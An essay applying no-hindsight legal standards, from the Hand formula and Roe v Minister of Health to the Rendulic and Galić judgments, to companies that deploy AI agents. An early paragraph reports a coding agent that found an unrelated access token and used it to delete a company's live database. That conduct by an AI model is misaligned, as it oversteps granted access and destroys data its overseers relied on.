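# Judging Deployers of AI Agents by What They Could Have Known Before Deployment

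## What it means to judge a deployer without hindsight

A no-hindsight standard is a rule under which a court judges a decision only on what the decision-maker knew, or could reasonably have found out, when making it. Lawyers call this the *ex ante* (before the outcome) point of view, as opposed to *ex post* (after it). The best-known version is the Rendulic rule in the law of war, which comes from a 1948 Nuremberg judgment and under which judges assess a commander on the situation as it appeared at the time. Judges in ordinary accident cases say they apply a similar standard. The question of hindsight now arises for companies that deploy AI systems, because a court that hears about an AI failure years later will know things about the system that nobody knew when the company deployed it.

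Suppose a payments firm sets up an AI agent to find and close customer accounts that fraudsters have taken over. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps towards a goal with limited human direction. In its first year the agent closes 10,000 accounts, 200 of them by mistake. The owners of those 200 accounts cannot reach their wages, miss rent payments and run up late fees, and they sue the firm. The firm is the deployer, the organisation that put the system to work for its own purposes. The company that built the system is the developer. The mistaken closures are an AI incident, an event in which the working or failure of an AI system causes harm.

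Something similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a coding agent there hit a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. PocketOS was using the agent itself, but the payments firm's customers need a court because they had no say in whether the firm used one.

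### The four elements of negligence

To hold the firm liable in negligence, the customers must prove four things: that it owed them a duty of care, that its conduct fell below reasonable care (the breach), that the breach caused them harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law recognises.

A duty of care is usually easy to establish between a firm and its own customers, though English courts are slow to find one where the loss is purely financial, unless the defendant has taken on responsibility for the claimant's affairs. A firm that holds people's money plausibly has. English lawyers would look at the contract first, as does the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement that a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos issued in July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, in *UKJT legal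 statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce expects contract to settle most liability questions and negligence to apply where there is no contract. A consumer contract for services in Britain carries an implied promise of reasonable care and skill, so whether the firm was careless tends to matter in a contract claim too.

Causation is harder to prove. The customers must normally show that they would have kept their accounts if the firm had not been careless. In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026) expects this to be the most difficult element for people who sue over AI, because the systems are opaque and developers update them often. The firm might also argue that the agent acted by itself and so broke the causal chain between the firm's decisions and the loss. But the taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is very likely liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless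 acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and the English firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *AI and liability* (2026) that the deployer cannot be vicariously liable for it as an employer is for an employee. A claim therefore has to rest on the decisions of the people who chose the agent, tested it or did not, gave it power to close accounts without asking, and decided how closely to watch it. On false statements by chatbots, Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports the taskforce's advice to look for carelessness in design, testing and deployment, and the same approach fits an agent that closes accounts. Most of those decisions come before the harm, so a case like this depends almost entirely on what the deployer could have known at that stage. The taskforce's statement does not bind any court, but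 Pinsent Masons, in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, explains that it is valuable because English judges have decided so few AI cases.

### Foreseeability and the Hand formula

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated harm of that kind. The defendant need not have been able to predict the particular accident, and lawyers disagree about how broadly to describe the "kind". Foreseeability alone does not make a defendant careless. Everyone can foresee car crashes, but driving is not careless in itself. Courts therefore need a way to decide how much precaution a foreseeable risk calls for.

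The best-known way to judge without hindsight comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by a US appeals court, the Second Circuit. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a New York pier, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with her cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because her attendant had gone ashore the evening before. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of the accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is careless if B is less than P times L. Hand added that the probability varies with place and time, and is higher when a storm threatens or in a harbour where tugs are constantly moving barges.

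For the payments firm, suppose that a wrong closure costs a customer $400 on average, and that an employee can check a proposed closure, and catch any mistake, for $3. Checking all 10,000 closures costs $30,000, which is B. The customers' lawyers will cite the actual error rate, which was 2%. At that rate, the expected harm is 10,000 × 0.02 × $400 = $80,000, and a firm that skips the checks is careless. But if the best evidence at launch put the error rate at 0.5%, the expected harm was $20,000, and the firm could reasonably skip them. The expected harm equals the cost of checking at an error rate of 0.75%.

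Perry (2024) objects that the usual version of the formula leaves out the costs a precaution imposes on third parties. In its example, a bus is taking medical staff to a hospital. Slowing down costs $50 on the usual count and spares pedestrians $500 of expected harm, so a driver who fails to slow down is careless. But the delay also costs the hospital's patients about $480 in lost medical services, which brings the total cost to $530, more than the harm avoided. The payments firm has the same problem, since thieves really do control some of the accounts awaiting a check. If the delay let them take an extra $60,000, the checks would cost $90,000 in total and would not be worthwhile even at a 2% error rate.

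### Courts already claim to judge ex ante

On paper, American law judges a firm by the error rate it could see beforehand, not the one that turned out to be true. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* is the American Law Institute's summary of US accident law, which courts consult although it does not bind them. Its section on negligence lists the "foreseeable likelihood" of harm, its "foreseeable severity" and the burden of precautions. *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (Zipursky, 2009) argues that there may be an objective, hindsight answer to how much precaution the risk justified, but negligence law is concerned with the answer a reasonable person would have given beforehand. The court should therefore use the 0.5% figure, provided the firm had good reason to rely on it.

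The leading English example is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). In 1947 two men had minor operations at the same hospital, and both were left paralysed from the waist down. The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, had injected a spinal anaesthetic from sealed glass ampoules, which he and a senior colleague kept in phenol, a disinfectant, to prevent infection. The trial judge found that phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Dr Graham knew that phenol in the spine would be a disaster and inspected every ampoule for cracks, but he did not know that a crack could be invisible. British anaesthetists first learned of the danger from a textbook published in 1951.

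The court found no negligence. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." Lord Justice Morris stated the rule more exactly, saying that a court should judge conduct in 1947 by the knowledge which "then was or ought reasonably to have been possessed".

The Hand formula shows that the rule against hindsight decided the case. A deep dye in the phenol would have revealed the leak, and Lord Justice Somervell observed that adding it would have required only a sentence to a nurse. The burden of the precaution (B) was close to zero, and the loss (L) was the use of two men's legs. On almost any probability of harm (P) that an anaesthetist would have estimated in 1954, leaving out the dye was careless. Dr Graham won because a competent anaesthetist in 1947 would have put the risk from an invisible crack at zero. Denning added that a hospital that continued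 the practice after the 1951 warning could not complain if it was found negligent.

In *Roe*, the anaesthetic's manufacturer was already using deep dye in 1947, and analytical chemists and some other hospitals knew of the method. The court still measured Dr Graham against competent anaesthetists, and noted that the one British paper anyone had traced on the immersion method did not mention deep dye. Someone deploying an AI agent today will find it harder to argue that a reasonable search would have turned up nothing, at least where the developer has published the system's known faults.

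### Three things people call hindsight

Courts on both sides of the Atlantic already have a no-hindsight rule for negligence. People still disagree about what counts as knowable and whether judges and jurors can follow the rule. Both disagreements get confused because people use "hindsight" to mean three different things.

*Roe* is about facts discovered later. In principle a court can exclude such facts by checking dates. In *Roe*, the operations took place in 1947 and the textbook came out in 1951.

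A bad outcome can sway people's judgment of a deployer even when no other new facts have come to light. Suppose two payments firms deploy the same agent after the same tests and with the same estimate of its error rate. One makes few mistakes that year, while the other closes 200 honest customers' accounts. A juror who thinks worse of the second firm's decision because of the closures is showing outcome bias. A juror who feels that anyone could have seen the closures coming is showing hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable once one knows it happened. Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, distinguishes the two because outcome bias appears even when people know the true probabilities. Checking when each piece of evidence became available won't remove either bias, since jurors in a lawsuit about harm can hardly avoid learning that harm occurred, and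 experiments since 1975 have found that people who know an outcome struggle to set it aside. When Peters wrote, however, researchers had not tested whether estimates made in foresight or hindsight were more accurate. If people underestimate risks beforehand, a jury's higher estimate may be more accurate but still unfair to a defendant who could not have known the risk was that high.

Safety standards can also tighten after the conduct being judged. The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) concerned knitting workers in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire whose hearing had been damaged before 1990. An official code of 1972 had recommended a limit of 90 decibels, and European and British proposals in the late 1980s lowered that figure. The court found for the employers. In practice, as Cetnik and Keen explain in *Noise-induced hearing loss at Supreme Court*, the average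 employer was not in breach for leaving workers without ear protection below 90 decibels before 1 January 1990. People already knew in those years that noise damages hearing, which is why the code existed, but their view of how much protection was reasonable changed. Even in a mature field with an official limit, two of the five judges dissented.

AI deployers have no such number. Och expects American courts to assemble the standard of care from industry practice, companies' own policies, voluntary frameworks, expert witnesses and after-the-fact assessments of what precautions were possible. Any of these can lead a court to apply standards that hardened only after deployment, and after-the-fact assessments can do so most easily. Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance, has expressed sympathy for the juror who must decide whether an AI company chose its safety measures reasonably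 ten years earlier, when the field was new and messy. If by then every payments firm has a person confirm each closure, a firm that did not do so at the start will look reckless, whatever its competitors were doing at the time.

### What the deployer knew, should have known, and could not have known

A court that sets hindsight aside must still decide which knowledge to attribute to the firm. Suppose the agent's mistakes fell mostly on customers who had recently moved abroad. If the firm's pilot logs showed this and a manager launched anyway, the firm knew. If nobody looked but a short trial would have shown it, the firm should have known. If the mistakes came from an interaction with another bank's data feed that neither the developer nor any other user had encountered, nobody could have known. In that last case, the customers bear the loss unless a contract or statute provides otherwise.

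Courts have to count what the firm should have known, because otherwise a firm would do best by never testing anything. Zipursky points to comments in the Restatement saying that a defendant can be negligent without having foreseen the risk, and that reasonable care sometimes includes gathering information. The Hand formula can be extended to cover this. Suppose the 0.5% estimate came from the developer's tests on other companies' customers, and a sensible manager would have seen a one in ten chance that the true rate for this firm was 2%. The expected rate is then 0.65% and the expected harm $26,000, so paying $30,000 to check every closure is still not worthwhile. But a $2,000 trial of the agent on old accounts is. If the trial reveals the 2% rate, the firm can add the checks and avoid $80,000 of harm for $30,000, a gain of $50,000. A one in ten chance of that gain is worth $5,000, more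 than the trial costs. On these figures, the firm was careless not to run the trial, though it was right not to check every closure.

Case law on employers suggests how far a deployer must go in looking for risks. According to the entry *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Ltd* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Lord Mance approved an earlier judge's view that negligence can consist in "an absence of initiative in seeking out knowledge", but also that courts should be slow to blame an employer for "not ploughing a lone furrow". An employer must therefore keep up but need not lead, though one that knows more than average may have to do more. For professionals who use AI, CMS's *UKJT consultation* reports that the taskforce's January 2026 draft treats failing to investigate a system properly before use as a likely breach.

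This middle category is the most vulnerable to hindsight. The court has to imagine what a trial would have shown, and the customers' lawyers will describe a trial that included people who had moved abroad. Before deployment, the firm faced a long list of possible tests and had no particular reason to pick that one. The category also grows over time. Och lists bias, hallucinations (false output that a system presents as fact), data drift, misuse and overreliance as already widely recognised risks, and warns that what was unforeseeable one year may be foreseeable the next.

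### Criminal guilt and civil compensation

Most of the war cases that produced the clearest no-hindsight rulings are criminal, while the payments firm's case is civil. A criminal court decides whether to punish someone, and the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. For most serious crimes, it must also prove something about what the accused actually knew or intended. A civil court decides who pays for a loss and needs only to find the claim more likely true than not. In negligence cases, it compares the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person, regardless of the defendant's state of mind.

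Giving a commander the benefit of the doubt in a criminal court may therefore let a guilty person go unpunished, whereas giving it to a deployer in a civil court leaves customers to bear the losses from a decision they had no part in. In *Roe*, Denning acknowledged the natural feeling that the two men should have compensation, but refused it because doctors who had to pay for every mishap would "think more of their own safety than of the good of their patients". That argument is strong for surgery but weaker for a firm that closes accounts by machine to save on staff. The war-crimes judgments are useful mainly for showing how judges reconstruct what a person knew on a given day, and extending their leniency to deployers needs a separate argument.

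## The acquittal of General Rendulic, 1948

The Rendulic rule is named after Colonel-General Lothar Rendulic, who commanded the German 20th Mountain Army on the Arctic front. In the autumn of 1944, his troops began burning down Finnmark, Norway's northernmost province. Rendulic later told a court that he had needed to delay a Soviet advance. The advance never came, but in February 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him over the destruction of Finnmark because the judges refused to hold against him what was learned later about the danger.

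### The retreat through Finnmark

Finland had been fighting the Soviet Union as Germany's ally, and Rendulic's army held the northern part of the front. On 3 September 1944 the Finns made a separate peace and gave the Germans fourteen days to leave. The judges thought this deadline impossible to meet, for reasons given in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), which reprints much of the judgment. Two of the army's three corps were in central Finland, about 1,000 kilometres by bad roads from the Norwegian border. The third was on the Arctic coast, beyond 400 kilometres of impassable country. In mid-October Germany took away the army's four best mountain divisions, about half its strength. The army took three months to leave Finland.

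Soviet troops attacked on 7 October, entered Norway on the 18th and reached the town of Kirkenes on the 25th, according to the legal scholar Nobuo Hayashi's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (Lieber Institute, 2023). They took up defensive positions near the river Tana, fought the Germans for the last time in early November, and advanced no further. On 28 October Hitler ordered Rendulic to devastate Finnmark and the neighbouring county of Troms. The next day Rendulic told his units to destroy every house and remove the inhabitants by force. His order repeated the statement in Hitler's order that pity for the civilian population was out of place.

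Rendulic's troops burned fishermen's huts, Sámi earth dwellings, churches and schools, and wrecked power plants, roads and boats. The prosecutors said the destruction reached 40 miles on either side of the only north–south highway. The judges called it "as complete as an efficient army could do it". They found no evidence that the evacuation had directly killed anyone, but Mohr (2025), in a review of the essay collection *Honest Errors?*, estimates that hundreds of people died and tens of thousands were displaced.

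Rendulic stood trial with nine other German officers in the *Hostage* case, so called because most of it concerned the killing of civilians in the Balkans in reprisal for partisan attacks. The Finnmark charge depended on Article 23(g) of the Hague Regulations of 1907, which forbids an army to destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war "imperatively" demand it.

The tribunal did convict him on other charges. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949), in September 1943 he ordered his troops in Yugoslavia to shoot or hang 50 hostages for each German killed and 25 for each German wounded. He received a twenty-year prison sentence, which the authorities later reduced.

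### How the judges reasoned

The judges first rejected the argument, made by all the defendants, that military need excused what they did in the Balkans. They wrote that an army must obey the rules even if that loses it a battle or a war. Rendulic could plead necessity over Finnmark only because Article 23(g) contains an exception for military necessity. A commander's judgement of military need therefore mattered only where the rule allowed for it.

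The judges declined to decide whether the destruction had really been necessary. They accepted that one could well conclude in hindsight that it had not been, but they felt obliged "to judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time".

The judges had to reconstruct the situation Rendulic faced. He knew that the Soviets had excellent troops, two or three land routes into Norway and ships that could land men behind him. He knew little about their intentions, and the judges accepted that extreme cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible. They also took the gun emplacements and foxholes still visible in Finnmark three years later as a sign that the Germans had expected an attack. This is better evidence than anything the defendants said in court, since it dates from the time and soldiers don't dig in against an enemy they think has left. But it proves only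 that the army feared an attack, not that anyone thought burning houses far from the coast and the roads would stop one.

The judges found that the conditions were sufficient for Rendulic to "honestly conclude that urgent military necessity warranted the decision made", and that he had committed no crime even if he was wrong.

The acquittal appalled Norwegians. In 1946 the International Military Tribunal, which tried the main Nazi leaders, had convicted Alfred Jodl, the general who passed on Hitler's order, over the same devastation.

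### "Honestly" or "reasonably"

Some later accounts print the key phrase as "reasonably conclude", which would be a different rule. The War Crimes Commission's text has "honestly", as does the American edition of the trial record quoted in Piątkowski's *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* (2013). Hayashi's article for the Lieber Institute quotes the passage twice, once with "reasonably" and once with "honestly". "Reasonably" is almost certainly a mistake, though an understandable one, because many lawyers now take the rule to require reasonableness.

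A conclusion is honest if the person really reached it, and reasonable if a competent person could have reached it on the same information. At the payments firm, a manager who never opened the pilot logs may sincerely believe that the agent makes no mistakes, which is honest but unreasonable. Another manager launches the agent to please an investor and doesn't care what the tests showed, but the results on file would have satisfied any careful person. Her decision is reasonable, but she would be lying if she told a court that she relied on the tests. The first manager would be liable for negligence, and the second probably would not. A criminal court that looks for guilty intent might reach the opposite result.

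The tribunal's phrase falls somewhere between the two tests. The judges asked whether the conditions were enough for Rendulic to conclude honestly that the destruction was necessary, which is partly a question about the conditions. They did not separately ask whether he had in fact concluded this. A commander in his position could have honestly believed it necessary even if Rendulic did not.

Yasmin Naqvi, an international lawyer, argues in *Honest Errors?* that phrases like "could honestly" and "limits of honest judgment" brought in an objective standard from the start. Mohr reports her view that the judges required both sincerity and reasonableness, and may then have misapplied that requirement. Her view has some support, because the judges also wrote that the facts must be "such as would justify the action". Hayashi, however, finds it unclear whether they ever compared Rendulic with a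 reasonable commander. A criminal court did not strictly need to make that comparison. The judgment, in the Nuremberg Trials Project's online trial record *Transcript for NMT 7* (1948), commits the judges to convict only on acts or omissions from which they could infer a guilty intent, proved beyond reasonable doubt. Under that test, even a foolish mistake might be enough for an acquittal if it was honest.

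### The duty to require reports

The same judges were much harder on commanders who said they had not known what their own side was doing. Field Marshal Wilhelm List, the senior German commander in the Balkans in 1941, had received reports of his troops killing thousands of civilians in reprisals. Several defendants claimed that such reports had never come to their attention, or that they had been away from headquarters during the killings.

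The tribunal held that a general commanding occupied territory must obtain adequate reports of what happens there and ask for more when a report is plainly incomplete. If he fails to, "he is in no position to plead his own dereliction as a defence". He is treated as having read every report he received, whether or not he did. General Walter Kuntze, List's successor, said he had never heard that troops were putting Jews and Gypsies into camps. The judges answered that he could not escape punishment "because he did not know that which he is obliged to know".

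The judges found it hard to believe that a German general would lose touch with events in his own area, because commanders had telephone, telegraph, radio and couriers. Units also reported daily, sometimes morning and evening, and sent summaries every ten days and every month.

The judges also held that a general on leave was still responsible for events that followed from his orders or general policy. He was not ordinarily responsible for a new decision that someone else had to make in an emergency, unless he approved of it once he heard of it.

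The tribunal did not convict on knowledge alone, however. It acquitted Hermann Foertsch, chief of staff to List and then to Kuntze, who had seen much the same reports as they had. In the passage quoted in *The Hostages Trial*, a teaching extract from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the judges stressed that he had no authority to command troops and had tried to get some of the orders withdrawn or softened.

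The judgment excused Rendulic for being wrong about the Soviets but condemned generals for not knowing what their own men were doing. Under both rulings, a commander answers for what he had been told by the time he acted and for what he would have been told had he asked. Rendulic could not have learned Soviet plans by asking, but his own divisions reported to him routinely. He had reports of the hostage killings, and the War Crimes Commission's summary of the evidence records that he "made no attempt to secure additional details of the killings". The tribunal convicted him on that charge and acquitted him on the Finnmark charge.

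The judges did not apply the duty to inquire to Finnmark itself, though they could have. In the closing speech that the Nuremberg Trials Project reproduces, the prosecutor argued that Rendulic had other ways of finding out about the Soviets. German units had been intercepting Soviet radio messages and questioning prisoners. General Dahl had testified that reconnaissance aircraft could fly for part of the day. Rendulic answered, in a reply Piątkowski quotes, that by mid-November his nearest airbase was about 1,000 kilometres from the Murmansk railway, the Soviet supply line, and that daylight lasted only a few hours. The judges accepted his account of the flying conditions and did not discuss the intercepts or the prisoners, at least in the passage that explains the acquittal.

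The prosecution's case also had weaknesses. The prosecutor said it was "safe to assume" that the Germans had left spies behind in the areas they gave up, which was a guess. He also said that none of Rendulic's troops had seen a Russian for more than a week when the order went out, which is hard to reconcile with fighting that continued into early November. His best witness was Ferdinand Jodl, one of Rendulic's own corps commanders, who testified that the destruction was so plainly unnecessary that he would resign rather than carry out such an order again. This testimony was powerful, but Jodl gave it after the war, when he knew that the Soviets had stayed put, and a court applying a no-hindsight standard should distrust such evidence.

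### What historians found in the archives

In *Honest Errors?* (Hayashi and Lingaas, 2024), historians, lawyers and ethicists re-examined the evidence 75 years after the trial. Their main finding is that Rendulic probably did not hold the belief for which the court acquitted him.

Rendulic feared an attack. In documents from the time, he considered several possibilities, including a Soviet invasion overland and a joint Soviet and British landing from the sea, and he had poor intelligence about all of them. He thought some destruction was necessary, and by early October his army was already destroying military installations as it withdrew. The idea of burning everything and deporting everyone came from Josef Terboven, the Nazi official who ran occupied Norway. His motive was political, since the Norwegian government in exile might return to a liberated north and would have less to govern if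 the region were empty. Rendulic at first refused to back even a voluntary evacuation, and he and his senior officers regarded the plan as a distraction from the retreat. Terboven took the plan to Hitler, who approved it on 28 October, and Rendulic carried out the order.

Little of this reached the judges. A Norwegian Supreme Court justice had sent the American prosecutors several thousand pages of evidence, but they had only a few of them translated. They never showed the court a report from May 1947 in which Rendulic told Norwegian interrogators that the destruction did not seem to have been necessary and that some of it could have been avoided. The legal scholar Emily Crawford adds that nobody challenged serious inconsistencies in the testimony, including Rendulic's own. The prosecutors also failed to ask why, if he was responding to particular threats in particular places, he had ordered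 the same destruction everywhere.

In an excerpt from the Nuremberg Trials Project, a defence-side witness told the court that "political reasons were also considered" in the order of 28 October, but insisted that the officers had thought it militarily necessary too. Hayashi criticises the judges for taking such claims at face value. They wrote in general terms about the uncertainties of war without working out what Rendulic knew, or could have found out, about each area at each stage of the retreat. They called the conditions "sufficient" without explaining why.

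Sean Watts, a law professor at West Point, dissents in the book. He finds that the evidence before the tribunal "fell well short" of proving beyond reasonable doubt that Rendulic had acted from some other motive. This seems right, since the court can hardly be blamed for not weighing Rendulic's own admission if the prosecution left it out. The editors, who look at the whole record, conclude that he acted neither in honest error nor in good faith. Both views can be correct, because the editors are judging Rendulic himself rather than the verdict.

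The rule against hindsight allows the use of archives opened decades later. It excludes later knowledge about the danger, such as the fact that the Soviets stopped at the Tana. Documents from October 1944 show what Rendulic thought then, no matter when they are found. Likewise, if a lawsuit against the payments firm turns up an email from before the launch in which an engineer warns that the agent misjudges customers who have moved abroad, the firm can't dismiss it as hindsight just because it surfaced five years later.

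### How the rule settled into law

The tribunal cited no treaty or earlier case for its refusal to judge commanders in hindsight. The rule spread anyway, mainly because states liked it. In 1977 they adopted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty that protects civilians in war. Several of its provisions depend on what attackers could expect beforehand rather than what happened. When ratifying it, a number of states added declarations making this explicit. Piątkowski quotes two. Germany's, from 1991, requires courts to judge a commander on all the information available to him at the time, "and not on the basis of hindsight". Britain's refers to information from all sources that is "reasonably available" to commanders.

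The British wording is stricter for a commander, because a report he could have had by making a phone call was reasonably available to him, even if he never made the call. Article 57 of the Protocol similarly requires attackers to take steps to verify their targets. According to Hayashi, attackers who make mistakes because they failed to check their information act unreasonably and in bad faith. Military manuals, including the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, state that officers' decisions will be assessed on what was known at the time. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, the Yugoslavia tribunal based its test on a reasonably well-informed person.

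Piątkowski applies the modern version to the German bombing of Wieluń, a Polish border town, on the first morning of the war in 1939. The Germans had planned the raid the day before, in peacetime and under no enemy pressure. Two reconnaissance aircraft flew ahead but couldn't find the town in the fog, and the commanders sent the bombers anyway. Some historians argue that intelligence reports of Polish troops made the raid an honest mistake, while others doubt that the two aircraft were looking for troops. If they were, it seems hard to dispute Piątkowski's conclusion that ignorance doesn't excuse the commanders, since they went ahead after their own check had failed.

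Lawyers disagree on whether an unreasonable mistake can be a defence to a criminal charge. Article 32(1) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, excuses a mistake of fact if it negates the mental element of the crime. Read literally, this covers foolish mistakes, because a person who sincerely thinks a hospital is a barracks does not intend to attack a hospital. Piątkowski reports that some textbook writers accept this reading and others reject it. Robert Cryer, an international criminal lawyer, would read Article 32 alongside the Statute's rules on command responsibility, which hold commanders liable if they "should have known" of their troops' crimes. Hayashi wants the court to require that mistakes be reasonable, since otherwise a commander could benefit from making sure he was never told. As of 2013, no defendant had raised the defence before the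 court.

It is well established that the law of war requires commanders' errors to be both honest and reasonable, but it is disputed whether a court may punish a commander for an honest error that was unreasonable. This dispute matters less for deployers, because their cases will mostly be civil.

### Reading the case for deployers

On most points, a company that deploys an AI agent is closer to List's position than to Rendulic's over Finnmark. The agent works for the company, on its systems and under its instructions, and the company can log everything the agent does. Like List's troops, the agent acts under standing orders while the people in charge are elsewhere. The payments firm can't know the fraudsters' next move, much as Rendulic couldn't know the Soviet army's. It therefore has a fair claim to leniency if a new kind of fraud fools the agent, but not if the agent keeps closing the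 accounts of people who have moved abroad and the logs would have shown it.

Rendulic's judges also treated months of destruction as the result of a single decision. The prosecutor said the burning went on until Germany surrendered in May 1945. By Hayashi's account, Rendulic could see by late November 1944 that a Soviet invasion from the east was unlikely. Other threats remained, but the tribunal never asked for the new justification that an order arguably justified in October needed by December.

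A firm likewise decides every day whether to keep an agent running. The payments firm launched on evidence of a 0.5% error rate, below the 0.75% at which checking every closure pays for itself. Suppose that after three months the agent has closed 2,500 accounts and 30 customers have complained, correctly, that the closure was a mistake. The error rate is then at least 1.2%, since other customers may not have complained. Checking the 7,500 closures still to come would cost $22,500 at $3 each. Leaving them unchecked would cost customers an expected $36,000 (7,500 × 0.012 × $400). So although the launch was reasonable given what the firm knew in January, carrying on unchanged in April was careless. If nobody at the firm was reading the complaints, the firm is still responsible for knowing what they said, under the tribunal's rule about unread reports.

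*Honest Errors?* also raises the question of whose knowledge counts in a large organisation. In its chapter on drone strikes, the philosophers Matthew Talbert and Jessica Wolfendale argue that a military distributes, suppresses and withholds information among its own people. They doubt that a mistake is still "honest" when the institution has discouraged anyone from investigating such mistakes. A company can do the same without any one person lying. Its support staff see the complaints, its engineers see the logs, and the manager who decides whether to keep the agent running sees neither. A court would learn much more by asking what reports a reasonable firm would have sent the manager than by asking whether the manager was sincere. The tribunal asked a similar question about List.

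In another chapter, the legal scholar Valentin Jeutner argues that the standard of the reasonable commander should be rooted in the values of society at large, not left to soldiers alone. Deployers will probably argue for a standard set by other firms in the same business, the equivalent of one set by soldiers. *Roe v Minister of Health* gives them some support, because the court measured an anaesthetist against competent anaesthetists. But anaesthetists in 1947 had a settled practice to be measured against, which most firms that adopted AI agents last year lack.

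A no-hindsight standard makes proof difficult because it focuses on what the defendant believed, and the defendant is usually the main witness to that. If the prosecutors had asked Rendulic why he burned the interior as thoroughly as the coast, he would have had to explain how that fit his story. Similarly, if the payments firm says it trusted the agent, lawyers can ask whether it let the agent close the accounts of its biggest business clients or quietly exempted them.

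Answering questions like that requires documents, and in a case about an AI agent the deployer holds nearly all of them. Norway had thousands of pages on Rendulic but still lost because they were never translated. A customer with a frozen account starts with only a form letter. If the firm kept no logs, a court that asked only whether it "could honestly conclude" that the agent was safe would have little evidence to test the answer, and the firm would benefit from having kept none. The judges who acquitted Rendulic provided a remedy in the same judgment when they held that a commander who failed to obtain a record could not rely on its absence.

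## Proportionality at the Yugoslavia tribunal: Galić and Gotovina

The judges who acquitted Rendulic never made clear whether a commander's conclusion had to be reasonable or merely honest. In 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the United Nations set up in The Hague to try crimes from the wars of the 1990s, chose reasonableness. It wrote a formula for it in the trial of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops besieged Sarajevo. In the later trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, the judges tried to work out what gunners had been aiming at from where their shells had landed. They convicted him in 2011, and the appeal judges acquitted him in 2012 by three votes to two.

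### The word "expected"

Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, prohibits an attack "which may be expected to cause" civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This rule, called proportionality, applies only to attacks on military targets. An attacker who aims at civilians breaks a more basic rule, called distinction, and no military advantage can justify that.

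The civilian harm and the military advantage being compared are both forecasts. The Galić judges pointed out that the treaty refers neither to the damage an attack caused nor to the advantage it achieved (ICTY digest, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic*, 2003). Suppose a commander shells an ammunition store after checking that the houses beside it are empty, and the shells kill a family that returned during the night. If the check was reasonable, the attack was lawful. A commander who fires a shell at a single soldier in a crowded market has broken the rule even if the shell fails to explode and nobody is hurt.

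Attackers must keep the forecast up to date. Article 57 requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm will be excessive. It also requires them to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. Bartels (2022) argues in *From the battlefield to the courtroom (and back)* that an attack with an otherwise acceptable level of harm may be disproportionate if the attacker could have gained the same advantage with less harm. Other lawyers disagree because they think the acceptable level of harm depends only on the advantage, whatever weapon the attacker picks.

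Better equipment can raise what the law expects of an attacker. Bartels quotes an example from Yoram Dinstein, a scholar of the law of war, about an enemy base with a children's day-care centre inside it. An attacker who fires a ballistic missile at the base from far away and hits the centre by chance has done his duty. But if the missile is guided and the person steering it can recognise the centre, that person must steer it elsewhere.

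The rule's weak point is the word "excessive". The Hand formula compares dollars with dollars, but a commander has to weigh civilian deaths against a military gain such as a captured hill. Bartels describes the wording as a compromise needed to reach agreement, and some negotiators worried at the time that it was too vague for criminal trials. W. Hays Parks, an American military lawyer, thought it would be unconstitutionally vague under US domestic standards.

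### The Galić formula

Galić commanded the corps around Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994. In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the trial judges wrote that a court deciding whether an attack was proportionate must imagine a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position. The court then asks whether that person, "making reasonable use of the information available", would have had grounds to expect too many civilian casualties.

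The imagined person has the perpetrator's rank, equipment and view of the city at that hour, but not his carelessness or wishful thinking, so a sincere but foolish belief fails the test. Bartels considers this test similar to the "reasonable military commander" standard suggested by the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor.

The information is whatever was available to him, which may be more than he knew. The formula doesn't settle how much effort he had to make to find it, though the duty to verify targets in Article 57 helps, and Canada's and Britain's declarations on the Protocol include whatever was "reasonably available". The Galić judges also explained that general information is enough to show that a commander had reason to know of his troops' crimes if it put him on notice, and that a history of abuses may oblige him to inquire further.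 They added that a court needs less evidence to find that he actually knew if he worked within a disciplined chain of command with established reporting systems.

A sniping case from the same judgment illustrates the requirement of reasonable use. On 11 July 1993 a sniper killed Munira Zametica, a 48-year-old woman, as she filled a bucket at the Dobrinja river, and he kept rescuers away by continuing to shoot towards her. The judges did not know what equipment he had. They reasoned that at 1,100 metres a well-equipped sniper would have seen that she was a civilian, while one with no optical sight or binoculars was reckless to disregard the possibility that she was one. He was at fault either way, so they didn't have to determine what equipment he had.

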